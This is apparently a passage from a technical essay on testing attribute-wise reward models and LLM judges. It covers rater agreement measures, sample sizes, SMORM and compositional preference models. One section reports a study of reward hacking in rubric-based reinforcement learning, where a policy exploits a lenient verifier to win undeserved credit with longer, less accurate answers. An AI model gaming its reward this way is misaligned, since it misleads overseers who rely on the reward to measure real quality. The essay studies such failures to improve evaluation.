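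Raters should grade one attribute at a time, to limit halo effects. They shouldn't see the head's scores, the intended label or the name of the model that wrote the response. Familiar and unfamiliar combinations should appear in random order, and the same people should rate both, because agreement can depend on who the raters are. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two groups of physicians gave verdicts on the same 82,500 response-criterion pairs. An automated judge scored 0.844 on a common measure of agreement with one group and 0.808 with the other. If different groups rated the familiar and unfamiliar combinations, a gap like this could look like a loss of accuracy on the unfamiliar ones.

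For correctness, raters also need expertise, sources and enough time to check claims. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compares crowd workers with experts on responses written in different tones. Crowd workers reported factual errors in 2.2% of the most assertive responses, and experts in 24.6%. In a less assertive set, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%. If the experts were right, the crowd workers caught at most 9% of the errors in the first set and 57% in the second. New ratings from the same crowd would therefore confirm the scores of a reward head that overrates confident wrong answers.

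At least two people, and preferably three, should rate each response without discussing it. The tester should keep every rating, since an average of 2 could come from three raters who all gave a 2 or from raters who gave 0, 2 and 4. Each rater should rate a few of the same responses again some weeks later, so the tester can measure how consistent that rater is.

### Percentage agreement, kappa and rank correlation

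The simplest measure is the share of responses on which a score and a rating match, after rounding the score to the nearest grade or converting it to pass or fail. Two raters who nearly always say "pass" will agree most of the time without reading anything, however. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

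HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with yes-or-no criteria, provides a real example. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a response meets a criterion. The physicians answered yes 77% of the time. Nearly all cases had exactly two raters, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Chance agreement is $0.77^2 + 0.23^2 \approx 0.65$, so 77.5% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.36.

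Many of the studies below use a different measure, macro-F1. The F1 for "yes" is twice the number of cases where both raters said yes, divided by the total number of yeses they gave. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. For two physicians with the rates above, F1 is about 0.85 for "yes" and 0.51 for "no", and macro-F1 is 0.68.

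On a scale from 0 to 4, a weighted kappa penalises a gap of three points more than a gap of one. Rank correlation measures only whether higher ratings go with higher scores, so a head that scored everything a point too high would still have a perfect rank correlation.

Kappa and rank correlation can also mislead when the tester calculates them within a single combination. Suppose the raters and the head each fail 95 of 100 long wrong answers, and their verdicts agree on 90 of the 100. Chance agreement is 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05 even though the head is doing well, because nearly every answer deserves the same verdict. Rank correlation can mislead in a similar way because answers with almost equal ratings have no clear order for the scores to match.

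For each combination, the tester should therefore report percentage agreement and average signed error. Kappa and rank correlation make more sense when computed separately for all long answers and all short answers, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each set. Even then, a head can rank answers correctly but give them the wrong scores. Head C, the invented correctness head that overrates only long wrong answers, gives long right answers a 4 and long wrong ones a 3. It ranks them perfectly, but its average error on the long wrong answers is +2.

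### How far raters' disagreement limits the comparison

A model can agree with a rater more often than two raters agree with each other, although people often treat the agreement between raters as the upper limit. Suppose that each rater gives the correct verdict 90% of the time and that their errors are independent. Two raters then agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of responses, but a model that is always correct agrees with either of them on 90%. It would agree with the majority verdict of three such raters on about 97%, because that is how often the majority is right.

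Real ratings follow this pattern. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians judged the same 911 items. Their macro-F1 was 0.756 against each other, but 0.858 and 0.898 against the final labels, which came from resolving their disagreements. Part of that gain is automatic, because the physicians' own verdicts helped determine the final labels.

A model can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other by relying on a cue other than the answer's quality. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares several models with human ratings, including ratings of answers to everyday questions. A single rater matched the rounded average of the others on 55.4% of those ratings, while the models matched the human label on 65% to 72%. But a rule that checked only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched the label on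 68.1%. The models may have judged the answers well, or they may have relied on a similar cue.

### How many judgments the test needs

Suppose a head agrees with raters on 80% of familiar responses and the tester wants to detect a fall to 70% on unfamiliar ones. The usual convention is to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and require an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, called 80% power. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, each group needs

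$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = 7.84 \times \frac{0.16 + 0.21}{0.01} \approx 290$$

judgments. Smaller differences are much more expensive to detect.

| Agreement on familiar responses | Agreement on unfamiliar responses | Judgments per group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | about 80 |
| 80% | 70% | about 290 |
| 80% | 75% | about 1,090 |

The formula assumes independent judgments, but three ratings of the same response are not independent. If one rater disagrees with the head, the others probably will too. With $m$ ratings per response and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the tester has to multiply the total by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For three ratings and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 2, so the tester needs 580 judgments on about 193 responses. Rating each of 290 responses once would take half as many judgments, but the tester couldn't measure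 disagreement between raters.

Graded scores contain more information than agreement alone. Detecting a half-point difference in average signed error takes only $2 \times 7.84 / 0.25 \approx 63$ responses per group if errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. Percentage agreement is still useful for yes-or-no criteria, which most of the recent comparisons with people use.

### Experts and models on the same criteria

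For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) recruited 38 professionals to write demanding tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. For each task, the professional wrote roughly 15 to 60 criteria and judged whether responses from three language models met them, briefly justifying each verdict. One finance criterion requires a memo to state that breaching a fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. The professionals gave 7,347 verdicts across the 80 tasks. Two further experts in the same field re-rated 1,127 of them, with very high agreement (kappa = 0.912).

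Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, used over 3,400 of these expert verdicts to test four language models as judges of the same responses and criteria.

| Judge | Cohen's kappa with experts | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.581 | 0.802 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.580 | 0.791 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.560 | 0.777 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.556 | 0.785 |

The models' levels of agreement were similar and well below the experts'. Yet GPT-5 mini was very consistent across repeated runs, with an average kappa of 0.943 between them. Running a judge several times is therefore a poor test of whether it is right.

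On 367 of the criteria, human raters without the relevant expertise repeated the rating and reached a kappa of 0.281 with the experts, while GPT-5 mini reached 0.455. For specialised content, comparing a model with non-experts could therefore make an accurate model look faulty.

Expert criteria have faults too. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded the chemistry tasks from another part of their study because some criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision. In Wang and colleagues' results, the best judges reached a macro-F1 of about 90% in physics, but none scored much above 70% in chemistry. The criteria may account for some of that gap, so low agreement in one group of responses can be due to the questions raters had to answer.

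The decision-model study is closer to attribute-wise scoring because one of its nine sets of ratings comes from HelpSteer2. Decision models choose from a fixed list of answers, give a probability for each, and write no explanation. The study compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models.

| Judge | Exact match with HelpSteer2 grades (%) | Match with HealthBench verdicts (%) |
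|---|---|---|
| Jev | 48.6 | 77.1 |
| Decider | 63.1 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.2 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54.6 | 79.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46.8 | 76.4 |
| Fixed guess that ignores the response | 60.0 | – |

On HelpSteer2, only the Decider beat the fixed guess, which does well because some attributes, such as coherence, nearly always get the same grade. However, the Decider's training data included HelpSteer2's attribute labels, so those ratings were not a fresh test for it. Some of the mismatch between the judges and the human raters may come from different ideas of what a 3 means, because the judges used the study's own wording of the attributes while the raters had followed the original guidelines.

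The judges often made the same errors, so asking a second model is a weak way to check the first. On HelpSteer2, Jev and the three language models had an average weighted kappa of 0.66 with each other but only 0.31 with the human grades. Across the seven sets of ratings that used graded scales, the language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident mistakes. They would have repeated about 50% if their errors had been independent.

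Borgohain and Mariathas cite a macro-F1 of 0.709 for the language model GPT-4.1 when its judgments on HealthBench are compared with physicians' judgments. Physicians' agreement with each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the benchmark's themes, so the model agreed with physicians about as well as another physician would have.

### No results by combination

None of these comparisons reports agreement by combination of attributes. ProfBench separates its results by field and by type of criterion (extracting information, reasoning and style). The HealthBench analysis covers themes, medical specialties and individual criteria, and the decision-model study covers datasets and individual criteria. These results therefore wouldn't show whether a judge that is accurate on reasoning and on style overall fails on reports that are badly reasoned but well presented.

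Regrouping the existing data would help only a little. ProfBench has 240 responses with about 31 criteria each, but only 3% of the criteria concern style. That is less than one per response, too few to sort the responses by how well they are presented. HelpSteer2 grades every response on all five attributes, so sorting is easy, but the decision-model study had at most 258 responses for any single criterion. If 2% of those were long and wrong, there would be only about five such responses.

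These studies also tested models that read written criteria. A head in an attribute-wise reward model learns its attribute from graded examples, so its errors could be quite different from theirs. The rating procedure would be the same for heads. The closest available ratings of suitable responses are probably the existing human ratings in HelpSteer2's validation set.

### What happens when a model optimizes the reward

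A language model trained on a reward tends to produce more of whatever the reward overrates. Its responses may therefore move toward combinations of attributes that were rare when the developers tested the scorer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* studies this process on medical and science questions. The policy (the model being trained) was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another model, the verifier, marked which criteria each response met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

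The researchers first measured the verifiers' errors on responses from the untrained policy. They used the majority verdict of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) as the reference.

| Verifier | Wrongly credited, medical (%) | Wrongly rejected, medical (%) | Wrongly credited, science (%) | Wrongly rejected, science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
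| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

They then trained the policy with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. At regular intervals, they calculated the weighted share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and had no upward trend.

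The share of new credits that were wrong could have risen without GPT-4o-mini becoming less accurate. For example, if it wrongly credits 10 new criteria at each interval, while the policy learns to meet 16 early in training but only 5 later, the wrong share grows from 38% to 67%. However, the total undeserved credit must also have grown, because GPT-4o-mini's rewards kept rising while the panel's levelled off. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36.

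GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B both wrongly gave credit to responses that met only part of a criterion, implied something they should have stated, or covered the right topic without making the required point. The wrong credits were split about evenly among these three types.

A better verifier did not solve every problem. The panel also rated responses from 1 to 7 on several dimensions, without seeing the criteria. These are the average ratings for the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B.

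| Dimension | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training thus produced longer, more complete and less accurate answers. HelpSteer's correctness attribute merges accuracy with completeness, so a correctness head could easily misjudge such answers. The table contains averages, so it doesn't show how many answers changed in all three ways. It also can't separate an unfamiliar combination from the other ways training changed the responses.

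### What a panel of models can replace

Three models can apply the same instructions to far more responses than people could rate, so a panel is practical for comparing verifiers, tracking a trend during training and choosing responses for people to examine. The researchers sorted more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by type of error, which would have taken experts a great deal of work.

Agreement within a panel doesn't show that its verdicts are right. Each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, but the decision-model study gives good reason to expect shared mistakes. The researchers compared the panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. The members' macro-F1 was 79% to 81%, within the range of agreement among human experts on similar tasks. But the responses being judged came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from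 the trained policy. If long, complete answers with false details mislead all three panel members, this check may have included too few of them to reveal the problem.

A small human study would fill much of the gap. By the formula above, detecting a rise in wrong credits from 39% to 65% would take about 54 newly credited criteria from the start of training and 54 from the end, assuming one criterion per question and equal weights. Experts who didn't know which stage each response came from could judge these criteria in a few days, which would show whether they find the same trend as the panel.

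### When people are inconsistent about unfamiliar responses

People may also be worse at rating unfamiliar combinations, which is an objection to this approach. A long, polished answer with one false claim is hard to grade, and raters may disagree about it more than about a short answer that is plainly wrong. The head's agreement with raters would then fall even if the head were as accurate as before. In this invented example, all errors are independent and verdicts are pass or fail.

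| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each rater | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the head | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement between two raters | 82% | 68% |
| Agreement between the head and a rater | 74% | 68% |

A tester who looked only at the last row would see a fall of 6 points and blame the head. The agreement between raters reveals the real cause. If $A$ is the agreement between two raters and $B$ the agreement between the head and a rater, the accuracy of the raters, $a$, and of the head, $b$, are

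$$a = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{B - (1-a)}{2a - 1}$$

For the unfamiliar group, these formulas give $a = 0.8$ and $b = (0.68 - 0.2)/0.6 = 0.8$, so the head's accuracy hasn't changed. The correction requires more data. If the raters' agreement with each other stays at 85%, you need about 490 independent judgments for each of the four rates, instead of 290, to show that the head's agreement fell by 10 points more than theirs.

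Having the same person rate a case twice helps separate two kinds of disagreement. If raters contradict their own earlier grades, the task is too hard or they are being careless, but if each is consistent and they still differ from one another, they probably have different standards. HealthBench's data can't be used to separate the two, because no physician rated the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at borderline breast biopsies and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time, so even experts can often contradict themselves.

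Clearer questions can reduce some of the disagreement. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medical evidence itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so clearer questions won't remove most of it. How strict each physician was also mattered little, and removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians hardly changed the overall rate.

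For long wrong answers, a clearer definition of correctness could state how much one false claim lowers the grade and whether that depends on the claim's importance. Testers can try the definition on a few dozen responses and revise it before the real ratings begin. They should then use the same definition for familiar and unfamiliar combinations.

Raters will still disagree somewhat, and how much depends on the attribute. *Diffusion Reward Models* reports that raters agreed completely on harmlessness for 87% of examples, which is unusually high. Its model predicts a distribution of ratings for each response, so a tester can check whether it predicts disagreement where raters disagreed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human ratings per example and found that reward models and language-model judges matched the average rating less well where people disagreed. If raters disagree more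 about unfamiliar combinations, the tester should compare the head's errors on familiar and unfamiliar responses with similar levels of disagreement.

Repeated ratings cannot detect an error that all the raters share. The crowd workers who overlooked factual errors in assertive responses could have agreed almost perfectly. To estimate such errors, an expert can plant the same false claims in short plain answers and long polished ones, then mix these answers with the others. If the raters find 45 of 50 false claims in the short answers but only 30 of the same 50 in the long ones, their ratings are too lenient for the combination under test. The tester then needs better raters, or more time for each answer, before using the ratings to judge the head.

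## What the accuracy of the combined reward can and cannot show

Expert ratings of every attribute are expensive, so many papers on attribute-wise reward models use a cheaper test. They take pairs of responses that people have compared and count how often the combined reward is higher for the preferred one. This is a sensible test of a reward that only has to rank responses. However, it checks just the combined reward, which can be right even when the attribute scores behind it are wrong.

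### How two errors cancel

Suppose a developer subtracts the verbosity score from the correctness score, so that $R = s_{\text{corr}} - s_{\text{verb}}$. Suppose also that people prefer the shorter and more accurate of two answers.

| | Correctness, rating | Correctness, score | Verbosity, rating | Verbosity, score | $R$ from ratings | $R$ from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
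| Other answer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | −1 | −1 |

All four attribute scores are off by a point, and the correctness head ranks the two answers in the wrong order. The combined rewards are still exactly right because the verbosity head overestimates the difference in length, and this error cancels the correctness head's error.

If the developer gives verbosity a weight of $-w$ instead of $-1$, the preferred answer should lead by $1 + w$ according to the ratings, but it leads by $-1 + 3w$ according to the scores. These leads are equal only at $w = 1$, and below $w = 1/3$ the worse answer gets the higher combined score. A developer who dropped the verbosity term ($w = 0$), as the HelpSteer2 team did, would therefore reward the less accurate answer.

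With $K$ heads whose errors on a response are $e_1,\dots,e_K$, the combined reward is right whenever

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k e_k = 0$$

The combined reward gives one equation for the $K$ unknown head errors, so with five heads, the errors can vary in four independent ways without changing the combined reward. Testing five sufficiently different sets of weights would rule out such errors if the tester knew the true combined reward under each set. Preference data don't provide those rewards, because people weigh the attributes in their own way and report only which response they like better.

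Errors may cancel systematically, because developers often choose the weights that give the highest accuracy on preference pairs. If a correctness head scores long responses too highly, a heavier penalty on verbosity corrects many of the rankings, so fitting tends to select it. The weights then compensate for the errors of these particular heads on the kinds of responses used for fitting.

### SMORM on unfamiliar prompts

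SMORM, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is the system that trains a preference head and several attribute heads on one shared network. With $w_S$ as the coefficients of the preference head and $W_M$ as those of the attribute heads, training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(w_S^\top f(x,y_c) - w_S^\top f(x,y_r)\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}\,\big\| W_M^\top f(x',y') - h \big\|^2$$

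The first term trains the model to score the chosen response $y_c$ above the rejected one $y_r$, and the second fits the attribute ratings $h$. The two terms can use different datasets. A user can then use the preference score alone (SMORM-F), the average of the attribute scores (SMORM-L) or the average of both kinds of score (SMORM-M). A plain average treats verbosity as a merit, but a higher verbosity rating on HelpSteer's scale doesn't mean a better response.

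In the main out-of-distribution experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on the preference dataset Skywork80K and on HelpSteer2. They used these models to improve a language model's responses to prompts from a different collection, Unified-Feedback. They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, with $n$ up to 405. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, scored the results.

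With reward models built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the judge's scores rose steadily under SMORM-F and SMORM-M. The established single-score alternatives each failed one of the two tests. With a stronger base model, Mistral-7B, ordinary single-score models showed no clear reward hacking on the unfamiliar prompts. SMORM still did better there, but not by preventing a collapse.

The researchers also measured accuracy on preference pairs. Here the training pairs came from Unified-Feedback, so HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench were the unfamiliar sources. GRM is a single-score model that is also trained to generate text.

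| Accuracy (%) | Training pairs | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-score baseline | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| GRM | 40,000 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
| SMORM-F | 40,000 | 72.9 | 77.4 | 73.0 |
| Single-score baseline | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| GRM | 400,000 | 73.8 | 79.6 | 73.4 |
| SMORM-F | 400,000 | 76.0 | 83.2 | 73.4 |

The improvement is substantial on HHH-Alignment but small on MT-Bench, where, with 400,000 pairs, an ensemble of three baseline models did slightly better than SMORM-F, at 73.7%. SMORM was also trained on HelpSteer2, unlike the baselines, so some of its advantage may come from the additional data. In a smaller experiment that took both preferences and attribute ratings from UltraFeedback, accuracy on RewardBench still rose from 52.9% to 56.4%.

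All the SMORM figures in the table come from the preference head. Attribute ratings influenced the network during training, but the test did not use the attribute scores. The SMORM-L results are more relevant because they are based on the average of the attribute scores, though they do not test each score separately. Joint training raised SMORM-L's RewardBench accuracy from 66.0% to 79.9% in one setting with Mistral-7B and HelpSteer2. In another setting, with UltraFeedback, its average accuracy rose from 76.3% to 80.7%, but its accuracy on the difficult chat prompts fell from 65.1% to 61.0%.

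The unfamiliar data came from a different source than the training data. Zhang and colleagues did not hold out any combination of attributes or report which combinations the test responses contained, so long wrong answers could have been common in both training and testing.

One analysis scored separate attributes, using SMORM's attribute heads to rate responses from language models trained with different rewards. Training with the single-score baseline raised only the complexity and verbosity scores, while training with SMORM-F raised all five attribute scores. This is suggestive, but the evaluation is partly circular because the preference head and the attribute heads share a network. A response that exploits a fault in the shared features could get undeservedly high scores from both.

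### What the theorem assumes

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the preference head alone does so well. If $r_s$ is the preference score and $r_m$ the average of the attribute scores, then for every prompt and response

$$r_m(x,y) \ge c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

The theorem assumes that the network's features are bounded and vary in every direction, and that both kinds of head have reached their best possible fit on unlimited data. It also assumes that the sum of the attribute ratings tends to rise with overall preference, or at least not to fall. One attribute, such as verbosity, may fall if the others compensate. This assumption about the sum is plausible for ordinary rated data, but if the overall relation is exactly zero, $c$ is zero and the preference score guarantees nothing about the attributes.

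Both sides of the inequality are the model's own scores, so the theorem doesn't connect them to what a careful rater would say about a response. It also concerns only the average, which is 2 if all five attribute scores are 2, but also if correctness is 0, verbosity is 4 and the rest are 2. A higher preference score raises only the guaranteed minimum for that average. With $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, preference scores of 4 and 2 guarantee averages of at least 1 and 0, but the actual averages could be 1.5 and 3, in the opposite order.

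The proof divides the attribute heads into a part that follows the preference head and a remainder, and $\varepsilon$ grows with the remainder. The bound is therefore most informative when the attribute heads mostly repeat the overall preference, but then they add little separate information about correctness.

A further theorem states that joint training reduces the expected squared error of both kinds of head. Its proof assumes that systematic error is negligible and shows that random variation shrinks. For a missing combination, systematic error is the main concern, because even unlimited ratings of the three familiar combinations would leave $\lambda$ undetermined. Joint training could help if the preference pairs included long wrong answers, but the paper does not test this.

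### A right ranking with the wrong correctness score

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of attribute-only and joint training on RM-Bench contains a real example of the problem. The table shows how much higher, on average, each model scored the right answer than the wrong one. It covers only the easy comparisons, in which the right answer is also the more elaborate one, and only those that the model got right.

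| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute ratings only | 0.19 | −0.07 | 0.61 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Joint training | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.30 | −0.31 |

The first model ranked these pairs correctly mainly because the right answers scored higher for complexity and coherence. Its correctness head scored the wrong answers slightly higher on average. If the differences in correctness score are roughly normally distributed, the variance of 1.69 implies that this head favoured the wrong answer in about 52% of the model's successes. In the jointly trained model, the correctness head contributed to the right result. The accuracy of the combined reward could not have revealed this difference, because every comparison in the table counts as a success.

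### Compositional Preference Models

An earlier system made a similar case for separate attributes without training any attribute heads. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, prompted a language model to rate responses from 1 to 10 on 13 features, including factuality, readability and whether there was enough detail. They used a separate prompt for each feature, added the length of the response and standardised the scores. Logistic regression then found the weights $\lambda_k$ that best predicted human preferences:

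$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{14} \lambda_k \big[s_k(x,y) - s_k(x,y')\big]\Big)$$

Only these 14 weights depend on the preference data, while the standard model in the comparison retrained Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter network, on the same data. "Compositional" here means that the overall score is built from parts. The experiments did not hold out combinations of features.

To test generalization, Go and colleagues compared each model with a reference model trained on larger and more varied data. They used the reference model to pick the best of up to 256 responses to each prompt, and checked how closely the other models' scores matched the reference scores as the number of responses grew. The compositional models' scores matched more closely than the standard model's. Since the prompts came from a held-out part of the same dataset, the comparison tested the models more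 on unusually high-scoring responses than on unfamiliar subjects.

To test for overoptimization, the reference model's preferences were treated as the truth and the other models were trained on them. Each trained model then chose the best of $n$ responses. If a model is reliable, its average score for the chosen responses and the reference score should rise together as $n$ grows, giving a rank correlation near 1. A separate test measured how often Claude 2 preferred the best of 16 responses to a random one from the same batch. HH-RLHF contains conversations with an assistant, and SHP contains forum posts and replies.

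| | Rank correlation, HH-RLHF | Rank correlation, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF (%) | Win rate, SHP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features from GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0 | 67.2 |
| Features from Flan-T5-XL | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2 | 58.0 |
| Standard model | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8 | 56.4 |

The GPT-3.5 version was tested on at most 16 responses per prompt because of its cost, so its correlations come from an easier test. The other two models are easier to compare because they share a base model. Their win rates differ clearly on HH-RLHF, but the gap of 1.6 points on SHP is well within the margin of error.

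Go and colleagues acknowledge that they used a language model in place of human evaluators. They chose Claude 2 because it had not supplied any feature scores, which avoids the most obvious circularity. But Claude was instructed to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and the 13 features include close equivalents of all four. If Claude and the model that scored the features both overrate the accuracy of detailed answers, the win rate can rise without the answers becoming more accurate.

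Splitting the judgment into features also explains only part of the gain. On HH-RLHF, the standard model had a win rate of 58.8%. With Flan-T5-XL, a single prompt about helpfulness reached 70.7% and all 14 features reached 74.2%, so most of the improvement came from prompting a general language model.

Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, repeated the tests with features that a program had discovered, using GPT-4 for the ratings. Fifty such features predicted preferences with 68.1% accuracy on HH-RLHF and 67.9% on SHP, compared with 68.9% and 65.9% for the original features. Quite different lists of attributes can give almost the same combined accuracy, so combined accuracy is weak evidence that any particular attribute is the right one. On SHP, the 50 features had the highest accuracy but the lowest win rate, 55%, again with a language model as the judge.

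### Ranking with fixed weights

Better combined accuracy on unfamiliar data is good evidence for using attribute scores to rank similar responses with the same weights. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its pairs strongly predicted how well a reward model chose the best of several responses. Success in reinforcement learning also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same model family.

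The test prompts need to resemble the ones whose responses the reward model will score. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 poorly predicted which reward model would train the better language model, and the correlation was negative. Accuracy on examples from the training prompts was more useful. Training also changes the responses. In the rubric experiment, it made answers longer and less accurate. A ranking that was reliable at the start may therefore not stay reliable.

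Later comparisons give some support to scoring attributes separately. In *Pragma-VL*, training with a single-head reward led a model for images and text to give the same stock refusals to harmful and legitimate requests, while parallel heads for helpfulness and harmlessness did much better. *CriterAlign* (2026), which predicts people's preferences between pieces of code, found a smaller benefit: judging criterion by criterion reached 61.8% accuracy, 1.4 points above a single overall judgment. This gain appeared only when the judge compared both responses directly on each criterion.

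### Changing the weights

Users who change the weights need accurate attribute scores as well as a reliable ranking. *JudgeProfile* (2026) shows why they might want to change them, because verbosity is associated with preferred responses in one dataset, Nectar, and with rejected ones in another, PPE Best-of-K. Suppose a developer reverses the sign of verbosity in the invented pair above, so that $R = s_{\text{corr}} + s_{\text{verb}}$. The two answers now tie at 5 points each under the human ratings, but the heads' scores put the less accurate answer ahead, 7 to 3.

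New weights can also improve accuracy while the attribute judgments stay the same. In *JudgeProfile*, the small model Qwen3.5-4B was 63.8% accurate with its own overall judgments and 68.6% accurate after the researchers fitted weights to six of its attribute judgments. A higher combined accuracy may therefore come from better weights rather than better attribute scores.

A score's range affects its influence on the combined reward, just as its nominal weight does. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) examines sums of scores on separate criteria, where satisfying one criterion may raise the total more than satisfying another. The sums ranked pairs markedly less accurately when this imbalance was negative, but correctly ranked all 419 pairs that had no imbalance. A head that scores everything near 2.5, like the invented Head B, would have almost no influence on the combined reward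 even with a large nominal weight.

### Reading the scores as reasons

Users may also read attribute scores to learn why one response won. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. They measured spurious correctness, the share of right choices whose stated reasons miss the decisive difference between the responses. For example, when someone is upset about a failed presentation, a model may correctly choose the kinder reply but give its use of bullet points as the reason.

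| | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 (%) | Spurious correctness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 |

When Lai and colleagues used these two models as rewards, the language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The two models may differ in many other ways, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and checked the models' reasons against them. Still, the models clearly differed in a way that mattered in training, and their nearly equal accuracy did not show it. The experiment tested written reasons rather than attribute heads, which could fail more or less often.

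The fitted weights can also mislead. In Go and colleagues' models, readability had a weight of +0.184 with GPT-3.5's scores and −0.120 with Flan-T5's, although the human preferences were the same. Most of the features correlate positively, so the regression can shift weight from one to another with little effect on the predictions. The negative weight is therefore not good evidence that people dislike readable answers.

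Go and colleagues also publish GPT-3.5's feature scores for several answers to a question about the history of the *Mona Lisa*. A score of zero is the average in the training data.

| Answer | Factuality | Enough detail |
|---|---|---|
| By Leonardo, in the Louvre (true) | 1.690 | 1.901 |
| By Bernini, sixteenth century (false) | −0.851 | −0.569 |
| By "Gian Lorenzo da Sica", late eighteenth century, with further details (false) | 0.278 | 1.901 |

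The longer false answer gets the painter and the century wrong, yet its factuality score is above average and 1.1 standard deviations higher than that of the shorter false answer, which has the right century. The combined score still seems to work, since the five features that the paper lists for this example, multiplied by their fitted weights, add up to 1.51 for the true answer and 0.74 for the longer false one. A program that picks the answer with the higher combined score would choose the true one, but a user who filtered out answers with below-average factuality would keep the longer false one.
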